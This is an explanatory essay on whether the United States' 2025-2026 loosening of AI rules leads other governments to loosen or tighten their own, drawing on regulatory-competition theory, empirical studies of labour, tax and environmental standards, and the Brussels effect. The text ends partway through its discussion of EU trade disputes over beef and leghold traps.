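# Does Deregulation by a Leading AI Power Spread Abroad or Provoke Stricter Rivals?

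## What did the United States deregulate, and what would count as others following?

When a government loosens its limits on pollution, bank lending or a new technology, other governments whose firms compete with its own can loosen their limits too, keep them or tighten them. Economists and political scientists call it regulatory competition when governments set rules to attract or keep firms, investment and jobs. The best-known prediction is a race to the bottom, in which competing governments lower their standards in response to one another until all are laxer than each would have chosen alone. Governments do not always behave that way, and researchers have spent decades working out when they do.

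The United States, home to the companies that build the strongest AI models on the market, began deregulating AI in January 2025, when the second Trump administration dropped most federal policy on AI safety in its first week. Over the next fourteen months, the administration published a deregulatory plan, attacked state AI laws and asked Congress to override them. In June 2026, the federal government began to move partway back toward oversight, starting with an order that asks developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for 30 days before wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this review as voluntary.

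### How little federal law there was to repeal

Congress had never passed a general AI law. The Congressional Research Service's report *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, of which fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions inside spending or defence acts. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, arguably the most expansive, directed federal research and set up a coordinating office and some committees. None of these laws gave an agency broad authority to regulate AI or banned any use of it.

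Instead, the country had an executive order, which a later president can revoke on their own. President Biden signed it in October 2023 and directed more than 50 agencies to take over 100 separate actions. The order covered issues including AI safety, privacy, algorithmic discrimination and job disruption, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. Most of the order bound the government itself. The main duties on private firms rested on the Defense Production Act, a law on mobilising industry for national defence. Companies did not need a licence to release a model, but developers of certain models with both civilian and military uses had to report to the government on training, testing and data ownership, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters'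 location and computing power.

The states were more active. By late April 2025, legislators in at least 48 states had introduced more than 1,000 bills that year containing the term AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. Colorado had already enacted a consumer-protection law for AI in 2024, and California had passed laws requiring developers to mark AI-generated content and disclose what data they train on. Much of the country's binding AI law was therefore state law, which is why the later federal measures target it.

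### The measures, January 2025 to March 2026

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duties lapsed with it. Three days later he signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. What agencies had already done under Biden's order stayed in place until it was reviewed. Trump told his advisers to carry out that review so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy.

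The same order gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The replacements came out in April 2025, and the memorandum on use is milder than "deregulation" suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service, it still directs agencies to adopt risk-management practices and to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient".

In May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights (the trained numerical parameters) of some closed models. Nvidia, the chip maker, had opposed the rule and welcomed its end, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), and the department promised a replacement without giving a date. The repeal is an awkward example of safety deregulation, because the rule governed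 who abroad could obtain American technology. The administration also still supported export controls in general, and two months later it proposed tougher enforcement and new controls on chip-making equipment.

Those proposals appear in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. The plan recommends many actions for agencies, some of them deregulatory. The budget office would work with every agency to find and repeal rules, guidance and interagency agreements that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Agencies that fund AI would consider how heavily a state regulates it before funding anything there. The plan also recommends reviewing all investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition agency, opened under Biden, along with its past orders and settlements, to see whether any of them unduly burden AI.

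The plan also keeps a good deal of oversight. It assigns the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with developers to evaluate frontier models (those at or near the highest capability at the time) for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also proposes stricter rules for federally funded laboratories that order synthetic DNA, which would have to use suppliers that screen orders and customers. This requirement would be enforced, replacing voluntary attestation.

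In a part of the plan aimed at other governments, the White House complained that too many efforts in bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G7 had promoted "burdensome regulations". It asked American diplomats to argue for approaches that favour innovation. Vice President Vance had already promised, at a summit in Paris in February, an American plan that would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime".

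State AI laws stayed in force. The plan does not override them, as NYU's *White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) points out, and Congress had recently rejected a ten-year moratorium on new state AI rules. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's CSET, reports at least two failed attempts in Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to curb state AI laws by executive order instead, with *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

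A president cannot repeal a state statute, so the December order relies on lawsuits and funding conditions. The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Agencies were also told to consider making other grants conditional on a state's binding promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. The order has exemptions for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and a state's own use of AI, but they apply only to the bill that Trump asked his advisers to draft for Congress, not to the task force.

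The White House published the draft recommendations on 20 March 2026 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The administration asked Congress for federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state law. States could no longer regulate AI development or penalise a developer for what someone else unlawfully does with its model. They would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children and consumers, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. Congress would not create a new AI regulator but would add some duties, mainly age checks and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm on services that minors are likely to use. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the recommendations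 as nonbinding.

The binding part of the whole series consists only of some reporting duties, an export rule and the government's instructions to itself. Executive policy and the message it sent about Washington's direction changed far more. A foreign government that "followed" the United States in 2025 was responding mainly to signals and diplomacy, because there was hardly any American statute whose repeal it could copy.

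### Three outcomes, and where to look for them

Downward convergence means that two countries' rules have become more alike and laxer over time. Upward convergence means they have become more alike and stricter, and divergence means they have moved further apart.

These terms describe where countries end up, not how they got there. Divergence, in particular, covers two different cases. If the United States loosens its rules, a government that does nothing ends up further from it, and so does one that tightens its own rules in response, but only the second is reacting to the American change.

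The answer also depends on whether one compares law on the books, enforcement or company practice. Law on the books means statutes, regulations and binding orders. Enforcement is what the authorities do with them, through investigations, fines and lawsuits. Company practice is what developers do, whether or not they are required to. The American measures show how easily enforcement can change while the law stays the same. The Action Plan's review of Federal Trade Commission cases could ease the pressure on AI companies without changing the statute behind those cases. Under the grant conditions in the December order, a state could keep its AI law but promise not to enforce it.

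Oversight in practice can also be stricter than the law requires. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, access to their major new models before and after release. No statute required this access, so the arrangement lasts only as long as both sides want it. The Congressional Research Service adds that the agreements did not cover every frontier company and did not let the public see the testing.

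Timing is another complication, because a government can keep a duty but delay its start date, as the European Union did in 2026 with parts of its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI by level of risk. Someone who tracked only acts of Congress would have missed almost all American deregulation in 2025, and tracking only legislation could lead to the same mistake about any other country.

### The reaction slope

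Economists have a compact way to describe how one government responds to another. Write s_A for the strictness of country A's standard and s_B for that of country B. Then

s_B = a + r·s_A

Here *a* stands for everything that shapes B's standard apart from A, such as B's voters, industries and legal traditions. The reaction slope, *r*, is how far B's standard moves when A's moves by one unit. If *r* is above zero, B follows A, so it loosens when A loosens and should tighten again if A does. If *r* is zero, B doesn't respond to A. If *r* is below zero, loosening by A provokes tightening by B.

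In an invented example, A cuts its standard from 4 to 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and B starts at 8, so the gap before the cut is 4.

| Reaction slope r | B's standard afterwards | Gap afterwards | What B did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 3 | Loosened by more than A |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | Matched A's cut |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | Loosened by half as much |
| 0 | 8 | 6 | Nothing |
| −0.5 | 9 | 7 | Tightened |

In the row for 0.5, B followed A, yet the two countries ended up further apart. When B starts out stricter than A, their rules converge downward only if r is greater than 1. (When B starts out laxer, any r between 0 and 1 is enough.) The European Union had much stricter AI law than the United States before 2025, so it could loosen under American influence and still be counted as diverging. For a strict country, it is more useful to ask whether it loosened more than it would have if the United States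 had not deregulated.

That question is hard to answer with a number. Economists can estimate r for taxes because tax rates are percentages, but AI rules have no common unit for comparing a reporting duty with a ban. For AI, the evidence can probably show only whether r is positive or negative.

### Why loosening together proves little

Even the direction of the effect is easy to get wrong. Two governments may loosen their rules in the same year because something else pushed both of them, which economists call a common shock. Industry lobbying is an obvious candidate, since the large AI companies sell in many countries and can take the same complaints to each government. Fear of falling behind is another. Trump justified the December order by writing that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". A minister in Paris or Tokyo could fear the same rivals and cut the same kind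 of rule without considering American law.

The size of the error is easy to work out. Suppose a shared shock changes A's standard by k and B's by m, and let h be the share of all the variation in A's standard that comes from the shock. If the other influences on the two countries are unrelated, a researcher who simply plots B's standard against A's will find

observed slope = r + h·(m/k)

If the shock affects both countries equally (m/k = 1) and accounts for half of the variation in A's rules, the researcher will find a slope of 0.5 even if B ignores A completely (r = 0). The error can also hide a backlash. If the true r is −0.5, the observed slope is zero, so B appears to ignore A even though it is tightening its rules in reaction.

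Giving in to direct pressure can also be confused with following American deregulation. If the United States threatens a trade penalty over a foreign AI law and the other government weakens the law, the United States caused the change. But that government was responding to the threat, and might have done the same if American domestic rules had never changed.

Separating these explanations takes more evidence than the fact that both sets of rules changed. Dates help, because a loosening that began before January 2025 cannot be a response to what Trump did that month. The reasons officials gave at the time also help, especially in private or in drafts, as does the behaviour of governments with little American trade or investment to lose. Washington's partial reversal provides another check. A government that was following the United States should start reversing too, while one that loosened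 its rules out of its own fear of falling behind has no particular reason to, unless it was persuaded by whatever changed minds in Washington.

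## Does competition for investment push standards down?

Governments might copy another country's deregulation for fear of losing business to that country. The French statesman and financier Jacques Necker set out the basic logic in 1788, according to *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022). Scholars of American company law later gave it a standard example. A company can obtain its charter, the legal document that creates it, from any US state and then do business in all the others. States loosened their chartering rules to attract the revenue, and Delaware won with rules that favour managers. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes how this "Delaware effect" became a model for competition between countries.

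In the argument that competition for investment pushes standards down, country A relaxes a rule, which makes it cheaper to produce there. Some firms move to A and others threaten to. Country B loses jobs and tax revenue, or expects to, and relaxes its own rule. That removes A's advantage, so A has a reason to relax again. Both countries end up worse off than if they had agreed to keep their rules. Radaelli's *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition* explains this cycle as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by making the selfish choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither made it.

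Competition for investment pushes standards down only if firms can move, the rule costs enough to make moving worthwhile, and governments care more about investment than about what voters want from the rule. These conditions often don't hold. Vogel and Kagan cite Spar and Yoffie, who expect firms to push rules down mainly when their products or key inputs are much the same everywhere, costs differ a lot between countries, and firms can move cheaply without abandoning much they have already paid for. Few industries fit that description. Complying with environmental rules has also cost most industries little, at least compared with wages. Voters may punish a government that accepts dirtier air to attract a factory.

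A race could still start without any firm moving, because ministers only have to believe that firms would.

Some economists think competition for investment is good. In 1956 Charles Tiebout argued that towns competing for residents would offer the mix of taxes and services that people want, and later writers extended the argument to regulation. On this view, a government that drops a rule to attract investment may be dropping a bad rule. Geradin and McCahery (2005), in *Regulatory Co-opetition*, consider both this theory and the race to the bottom overstated. They also note that even supporters of competition accept that it fails when the harm crosses borders, because a government can then win the investment while foreigners bear part of the damage. Some of the risks that AI safety rules address, such as cyberattacks, cross borders easily.

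### A worked example

A small model shows what determines how far B follows A. Suppose that B chooses a standard of strictness s_B, and that the standard is worth

b·s_B − (c/2)·s_B²

to B. The first term is the protection that the rule provides. The second is its cost at home, which rises faster and faster as the rule gets stricter. Without foreign competition, B would choose b/c, the point at which a little more strictness costs as much as it gains. Now add a loss for being out of line with A:

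(k/2)·(s_B − s_A)²

The number k is large when firms can move easily, when the rule is expensive and when the government badly wants the investment. B does best where the slope of its total payoff is zero:

b − c·s_B − k·(s_B − s_A) = 0

which gives

s_B = (b + k·s_A)/(c + k)

The reaction slope, r, is therefore k/(c + k). Suppose b = 10, c = 1 and k = 1, and both countries start at 10. If A cuts its standard to 4, B's best standard falls to 14/2 = 7, so B cuts half as much as A. If k is 0.1, the same cut by A lowers B's best standard only to 10.4/1.1, or about 9.5, because B's firms have little reason to leave.

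Because k/(c + k) always lies between 0 and 1 when k is positive, the model only allows B to follow A part of the way. It rules out B matching A's cut in full or tightening in protest.

The penalty is also symmetrical, which is odd for a model of investment. If A is at 10 and B is at 6, B incurs the penalty, although its laxer rule ought to attract firms. A more realistic penalty would apply only when B is stricter than A. B would then follow A down from 10 as before, but if A went above 10, B would stay where it was. Researchers who test for a race to the bottom often look for this one-sided pattern.

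The symmetrical penalty also leaves out the temptation to undercut. Two identical countries at 10 have no reason to move, because neither is out of line. To put the temptation back, replace the squared penalty with k·(s_B − s_A), which B loses when it is stricter than A and gains when it is laxer. With k = 1, these are B's payoffs:

| | A's standard is 10 | A's standard is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| B's standard is 10 | 50 | 49 |
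| B's standard is 9 | 50.5 | 49.5 |

B does better at 9 whichever standard A picks. A faces the same figures, so both countries choose 9 and get 49.5 each, when staying at 10 would have given them 50 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, but r is zero here, because B's best standard doesn't depend on A's. So competition can hold standards down everywhere even if no government reacts to another's rule changes. A new cut by a large country would then not change standards abroad, because the others had already cut as far as they wanted to.

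Making it easier for investment to cross borders doesn't always weaken rules, even in theory. *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights* (Im and McLaren, 2021) presents a model in which multinational firms choose where to place parts of their supply chains, and governments choose how much bargaining power to give workers. Stronger rights give workers a larger share of the profits but drive some firms to rival countries and discourage investment in the industry as a whole. Lowering the cost of doing business across borders doesn't change workers' rights in the model.

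### Have standards actually fallen?

*'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* (Holzinger and Sommerer, 2011) contains the most direct count of how governments changed their environmental rules. Earlier studies had mostly looked at pollution levels or at where firms invested, which are only indirect signs of what governments decide. Holzinger and Sommerer tracked 17 numerical standards, such as the permitted lead content of petrol, in 24 mostly European countries from 1970 to 2005. Of the 918 changes they found, 865 made a rule stricter and 53 made one laxer.

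Even the count of 53 overstates the loosening. Sixteen came from a switch to a different test for car exhaust, which raised the numerical limit without relaxing the rule. Many others came from Mexico and eastern European countries. Several of these countries had kept extremely strict limits in law for their reputation but never applied them, and in the 1990s they replaced them with limits they could meet. Germany, however, did relax some ambitious recycling targets. Holzinger and Sommerer also counted every new standard as a tightening, however weak, which makes the upward trend look somewhat stronger.

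Their figures also allow a comparison between kinds of rule. A product standard governs the thing sold, such as a car, while a process standard governs how a firm makes it, such as what a factory may discharge into a river. The usual theory is that process standards are more exposed to competition, because a firm can escape them by producing elsewhere and shipping the goods back. Adding up the changes for each kind gives this:

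| Kind of standard | Changes | Made laxer | Share made laxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 569 | 19 | 3% |
| Process | 253 | 24 | 9% |
| Unrelated to trade (motorway noise, recycling targets) | 96 | 10 | 10% |

Governments loosened process standards more often than product standards. But they loosened rules unrelated to trade as often as process standards, so competition for factories is a poor explanation for the difference.

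Holzinger and Sommerer used regressions to find out what drove the tightening, estimating how strongly each factor was associated with it when the others were held fixed. Neither a country's openness to trade nor its inflow of foreign investment had a statistically significant effect. Joining the EU and joining international environmental agreements were both associated with more tightening in most of the regressions. Holzinger and Sommerer suggest that governments escaped competition by agreeing on common rules, much as firms in a cartel agree on prices. Once the EU has set a minimum standard, its members can't undercut one another by going below it.

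That explanation limits what the study can show about AI, because these governments had binding common rules to protect them from a race, and the United States and the EU have no such agreement on AI safety. The study also doesn't estimate r. It shows that standards rose, which could happen even if competition kept them from rising further.

Broader arguments from trends have the same problem. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours free trade, calls the race to the bottom a myth, noting, for example, that the share of children in child labour worldwide fell from 16% in 2000 to 9.6% in 2020. The figures rule out a general collapse of working conditions, but they can't show how a government responds when a competitor relaxes a rule, because growing wealth could improve conditions while competition slowed the improvement.

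### Estimating how far governments follow one another

To measure the response itself, economists relate each country's standard to an average of everyone else's:

s_i = a_i + r·(weighted average of the other countries' standards) + other influences

Here a_i is a constant for country i, and the weights reflect how much each foreign country should matter to it. The researcher collects data for many countries over many years and estimates r. Since the countries influence one another, a simple comparison would confuse B's effect on A with A's effect on B. Researchers try to avoid this by using only the part of foreign standards that they can predict from foreign conditions, such as which party governs. The method works only if those conditions don't affect country i's rules except through foreign standards.

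Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, applied the method to 148 mostly developing countries from 1985 to 2002. They measured labour rights with an index of 37 kinds of violation of collective rights, such as limits on strikes or on joining a union. Weighting countries by the size of their economies, they found a slope of 0.41, meaning that if all other countries lowered their labour rights by one point, a country would lower its own by 0.41 points. Labour rights were getting worse over the period, so they read the result as a race to the bottom. The published version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), covers 135 countries over 17 years and also finds that countries' standards move together, most strongly among developing countries whose standards are already weak.

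The slope of 0.41 applies when all other countries cut their standards at once. The slope for a single country is 0.41 multiplied by that country's weight. For a country with a quarter of the total weight, it would be about 0.1, before counting knock-on effects through third countries. If labour rights are any guide to AI, even a very large economy acting alone would therefore lower standards elsewhere only slightly.

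There is also reason to doubt the 0.41 estimate. In the 2011 version, Davies and Vadlamannati allowed for a steady worldwide trend in labour rights. When they instead allowed for anything that affected all countries in a given year, the slope fell to −5.8. They attribute this to how the average is built. Each country's own score is left out of the average it is compared with, so a country with strong rights always faces a slightly weaker average than its neighbours do, which pushes the estimate down. They are probably right that −5.8 is meaningless, since no government would tighten by nearly six points because the others loosened by one. But the positive estimate may still partly reflect irregular shocks that a steady trend can't capture, such as a debt crisis that hits many countries in the same few years.

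Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi repeated the analysis for export competition and found no race to the bottom. They gave more weight to countries that sell similar goods in large quantities, and looked only at cases in which competitors' labour practices had worsened, which should set off a race. The estimated response was close to zero and statistically insignificant in both of their datasets, which covered 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and 144 countries from 1994 to 2010.

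Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also tested for "regulatory chill", in which competition keeps governments from raising standards but doesn't make them lower any. If chill were common, governments should improve their labour practices once their competitors do. They found no sign of that either. However, they studied competition for export markets, while Davies and Vadlamannati had in mind competition for investment, so both results may be correct.

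Evidence on investment gives more support to the idea of a race to the bottom. In *A race to the bottom?*, Olney (2013) studied rules that protect employees from dismissal in 26 OECD countries. Countries that weakened these rules received more foreign investment, and countries undercut one another's rules. The effect on investment was larger for the more mobile kinds, as one would expect if firms were choosing locations for their lax rules. However, hiring and firing rules affect a large part of a firm's spending, so they are more likely than most safety rules to influence where it invests.

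### Tax, the strongest case

The theory should work best for corporate tax, and for a long time it seemed to. The average rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from nearly 50% in the early 1980s to under 35% by 2001. *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) studied 21 of these countries between 1982 and 1999 and found that they reacted to each other's taxes, but only if they had removed their controls on moving capital across borders. Removing those controls accounted for nearly all of the fall in rates that the paper's model predicted. This is good evidence that competition for mobile capital pushed rates down, because a common cause unrelated to mobile capital would also have affected countries that kept their controls.

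*Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?*, an earlier version by Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2002), also found that countries with high taxes responded more strongly to cuts elsewhere. A country with strict rules may therefore be under more pressure to loosen them than the average response across countries would suggest.

But within the United States, states may respond to tax cuts elsewhere by raising their own taxes. *Tax Competition among U.S. States* (Chirinko and Wilson, 2017) studied how the 48 contiguous states taxed capital from 1965 to 2006. Taxes fell across the country. No state offered a tax credit for investment in 1968, and half of the 48 had introduced one by 2006. In a simple analysis of the data, states tend to cut taxes when other states do, which looks like a race to the bottom. The result reversed when Chirinko and Wilson allowed for delayed responses, since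 capital takes years to move, and let national events affect some states more than others. Leaving out either change brought back the original result.

A negative slope can arise because capital moves between states when their taxes change. When a neighbouring state raises its tax, capital flows into the home state, which collects more revenue and can afford to cut its own rate. When the neighbour cuts its tax, the home state loses revenue and may have to raise its rate to pay for schools and roads. Chirinko and Wilson conclude that the states cut taxes together because the same national and global changes affected all of them.

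This reason for moving in the opposite direction doesn't apply to AI safety rules, because they raise little or no revenue, but the warning about common shocks still applies.

### Enforcement

US states enforce largely the same federal environmental law, but they can inspect factories and punish offenders more or less often. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied state enforcement of air, water and hazardous-waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to enforcement in the states they compete with for investment, including when doing so would make them less attractive to firms. This doesn't fit a race to the bottom, in which states should respond only when their own enforcement is stricter, because only then are they at a disadvantage.

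Other results conflict with this. *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007) reviews a study of mine safety in which states changed their enforcement when they were stricter than their competitors and left it alone when they were laxer. It also covers a study of pollution-control costs that found the reverse, with states following stricter neighbours and ignoring laxer ones. Konisky suspected that states differed in ways the averages didn't show, and tested whether those with small, slow-growing, polluting or easily moved industries were more likely to race. Only small size seemed to matter, and the evidence for it was modest.

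Konisky later changed position in a paper with Woods, *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, which examined 35 years of enforcement of surface-mining and air-pollution rules and did find the lopsided pattern. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents, which could mean that states compete harder when the federal government is less likely to step in, although other differences between administrations could also explain it. The longer record deserves more weight than the 2007 result, but it includes mining, and a mine owner's choices between states differ from those of a chemical company or a software firm.

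Labour rights show a similar split between law and enforcement. Davies and Vadlamannati found that a country's labour practices followed those of its competitors more reliably than its labour laws followed theirs. Countries that had ratified the main international conventions on union rights tended to have better laws and worse practices. A government may pass a law to satisfy critics abroad and then ignore violations to please investors.

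### Why taxes and enforcement give way more easily

A company knows that a lower tax rate on its profits will save it money. The cost of a safety rule is harder to predict, and the company may have to meet the same rule anyway to sell its product. Devereux and colleagues point out that voters also follow corporate tax less closely, because it is complicated and doesn't affect them directly. Cutting it is therefore less politically risky for a minister than allowing more lead in petrol.

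Product rules are better protected than process rules because companies can't avoid them by moving a factory abroad. A car made abroad must still meet the emission limits of the country where it is sold, and trade law often lets governments keep out goods that don't meet health or environmental standards. Product rules can even raise standards in exporting countries, which is known as the California effect.

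Enforcement is also easy to relax, because a regulator can carry out fewer inspections this year and more next year without a vote in parliament, and often without outsiders noticing. It can also enforce a rule less strictly for one important employer without changing it for everyone else.

Part of the contrast may come from measurement. Tax rates and inspection counts are numbers that change often, while a written rule may stay the same for a decade. Studies of written rules therefore have fewer changes to analyze and will more often miss a real response.

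Competition for investment can also weaken written law. Many American states have passed "no more stringent" laws, which forbid their environmental agencies to set stricter pollution limits than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, examined the timing and breadth of these laws and found that economic competition between states helped spread them. The laws leave existing federal standards in place and are politically easier to pass than an open repeal. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a government promising not to go beyond what other countries require.

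### What can move in AI?

None of these studies covers AI, but they suggest checking whether investment can move, whether a rule is expensive enough to make it move, and whether a company that moves actually saves money.

A company planning a data centre can choose among countries, but once the centre is built, much of the investment is in buildings and power connections that can't be moved. Electricity, land, building permits and taxes all affect the choice of site. An AI safety rule affects it only if the rule depends on where a company trains or runs its models. Biden's executive order included such a rule, a duty to report very large computing clusters, but reporting a cluster costs little compared with building one.

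Start-ups are easier to move because they own few fixed assets. But moving doesn't necessarily free them from the rules. The EU AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, so a start-up that moves from Paris to Boston and sells hiring software to French employers still has to comply. To avoid the Act, it would have to give up its EU customers. A founder might still leave for easier access to investors or a larger home market, but cite the rules as the reason.

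Engineers can also move abroad, but AI laws mostly bind companies. A law would move many engineers only if it changed where the jobs are or how well they pay.

A company can move its incorporation more easily than anything else, but doing so is probably the least useful way to avoid AI rules. Delaware could attract companies because its law on shareholders and managers applied to any company chartered there, wherever it did business. Rules on AI safety usually depend on where a company develops, sells or uses a system, which a new charter wouldn't change.

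Relocation is therefore a plausible response to expensive limits on developing AI, but a much less plausible response to rules on selling it. A study of whether AI rules moved investment in 2025 or 2026 would have to compare similar projects in places with and without a new rule, before and after it took effect, while allowing for power prices, taxes and subsidies. American states would suit such a study because they differ in their policies but share many institutions, which is why Chirinko and Wilson chose them to study tax.

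A company's announcement that it is building elsewhere because of regulation is weak evidence on its own that regulation drove the decision. Threatening to leave is one of the main ways firms can get a rule changed, so they have a reason to blame regulation even when they chose the site for its cheap electricity. The threat can sway a government even if it is false. Governments with small economies and few AI employers are the most likely to give in because they would lose the most if a company left.

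On this evidence, if the United States loosened its AI safety rules, competition for investment would probably lead other governments to loosen theirs only a little, and more by enforcing them leniently than by repealing them. Cheaper model testing would also do little to attract a company that mainly needs power and land. Governments that want data centres can compete with tax breaks, cheap electricity and quick building permits without changing their safety rules.

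## When does a strict large market pull others up?

A large market with strict product rules can pull standards up elsewhere, even though competition for investment can push them down. Foreign companies have to meet the rules to sell there, and some of them then sell the stricter product everywhere. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. Federal law lets California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the national ones, and its market was too large for carmakers to give up. German carmakers, which were already building cleaner cars for the American market, later supported tighter limits in Europe, where rivals that sold few cars in America were less prepared to meet them.

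Anu Bradford, a Columbia law professor, later described the same pull from the EU and named it the Brussels effect. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules in countries that don't require them, and de jure when other governments write similar rules into law. The German carmakers show how company practice can lead to new law. A company that already meets a strict rule loses little if its home government adopts it, while its competitors may lose a lot.

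The pull only works upward. A car that meets California's emissions limits can be sold in a state with looser ones, but a car that meets only the looser limits can't be sold in California. If the United States relaxes an AI rule, European developers can keep selling the same product there, and American developers still have to meet European rules to sell in Europe. Trade in products therefore gives other governments little reason to follow American deregulation. European developers may face cheaper competitors in the American market, but they can respond by selling Americans a version that meets only American rules, without any change in European law.

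### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that a market's rules spread this way only if five conditions hold. The market must be large enough that a company loses more by leaving than by complying. It needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. Its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. They must apply to something that can't easily move abroad (an "inelastic target"). Companies must also find it hard or expensive to make one product for the strict market and another for everyone else ("non-divisibility").

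Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to the European Commission's draft of the AI Act. They expected makers of medical devices to keep selling in the EU whatever the rules required, because the EU is among the largest buyers of their products. The Commission's power to block a merger between two foreign companies that sell enough in Europe is an example of regulatory capacity. When the EU's chemicals law, REACH, took effect, it was stricter than American law because it made companies supply safety data on chemicals that they could sell in the United States without that data.

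Consumers are the usual inelastic target. A family in Lyon won't move abroad to buy a cheaper toy, so a toy maker must meet EU rules to sell to them. The pull may be weaker for factory robots, because a manufacturer that dislikes the robot rules could move production abroad.

Medical devices are hard to make in different versions for different markets, because much of the development cost goes into safety and effectiveness studies, and a second version might need its own. Software is often easier to vary by market. After Europe revised its rules on driver assistance in 2018, Tesla used a software update to cut back Autopilot features in its European cars and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

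### One version, two or none?

Suppose that a company has already built a version of its product for the strict market. Let D be the cost of building and maintaining a second, looser version. Let c be the extra cost of compliance for each user, and N the number of users outside the strict market. The company will use the strict version everywhere if

D > c·N

If a second version costs €50 million and compliance costs €2 per user, a company with 20 million outside users would keep one version, because giving them all the strict version would cost only €40 million. A company with 100 million outside users would spend €200 million to do the same, so it builds the second version and saves €150 million. The two options cost the same at 25 million outside users.

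The largest companies are the most likely to split their products when compliance has a noticeable cost per user, because they can spread the cost of a second version over more users. A company with 500 million users outside Europe would save money by building a €50 million second version if compliance cost more than 10 cents per user. The second version also has to be legal where the company sells it. If American law had the same requirements as European law, companies would have no reason to build one, so deregulation in Washington makes splitting more attractive.

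Much of what AI rules require costs the same regardless of the number of users. For example, a developer pays once to test a model for dangerous capabilities. But human supervision costs more as a company gains users, because it needs more supervisors. Siegmann and Anderljung compare such supervision to content moderation at Facebook, which by one estimate employed between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators in 2021.

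The cost of a second version, D, depends on how early in development the versions have to separate. A rule about training data may require the company to train two models, but if a rule requires a chatbot to identify itself as a machine, the company can add a line of text for European visitors only.

Customers' reactions matter too. If people outside the strict market will pay v more for the strict version, the condition becomes

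D > (c − v)·N

In the example above, a v of €1 raises the break-even point from 25 million users to 50 million, and at €2 the company keeps one version whatever its size. If the strict version is worse and each user pays €1 less for it, the break-even point falls to about 17 million. Customers may have liked the strict version in the case of privacy. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 thesis which found that 58% of popular websites gave Americans the right to have their data erased and the right to take it to another service, both of which come from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. But California had passed its own privacy law by then, so the GDPR may not explain all of this.

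A company can also leave the strict market. Suppose it has 40 million users there and would earn €200 million from them over the product's life, before compliance costs. Compliance costs €2 per user, or €80 million in total. If adapting the product costs another €100 million, the company still makes €20 million and stays, but if adapting it costs €150 million, the company would lose €30 million by staying and does better to leave.

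Delaying a launch is less drastic. The company gives up some months of profit, but in the meantime regulators may clarify the rule, or soften it because customers complain about missing out. A company may therefore delay as a bargaining tactic even when it could afford to comply.

### Beef, fur and the limits of the pull

Sebastiaan Princen compared two disputes in which the EU used access to its market against practices that were legal in the United States and Canada. In the first, the EU banned growth hormones in cattle and from 1989 refused beef from treated animals. The United States kept its rules and imposed retaliatory tariffs. Together with Canada, it won a case at the World Trade Organization in 1998, but the EU kept its ban. American ranchers who wanted European customers could raise some of their cattle without hormones and continue treating the rest.

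The second dispute was about leghold traps, which grip an animal by the leg. In 1991 the EU banned them and threatened to stop importing the fur of certain species from countries that neither banned the traps nor met international standards for humane trapping. This time the exporting countries made some concessions. Canada signed an agreement on humane trapping standards in 1997, and the United States accepted a weaker understanding.

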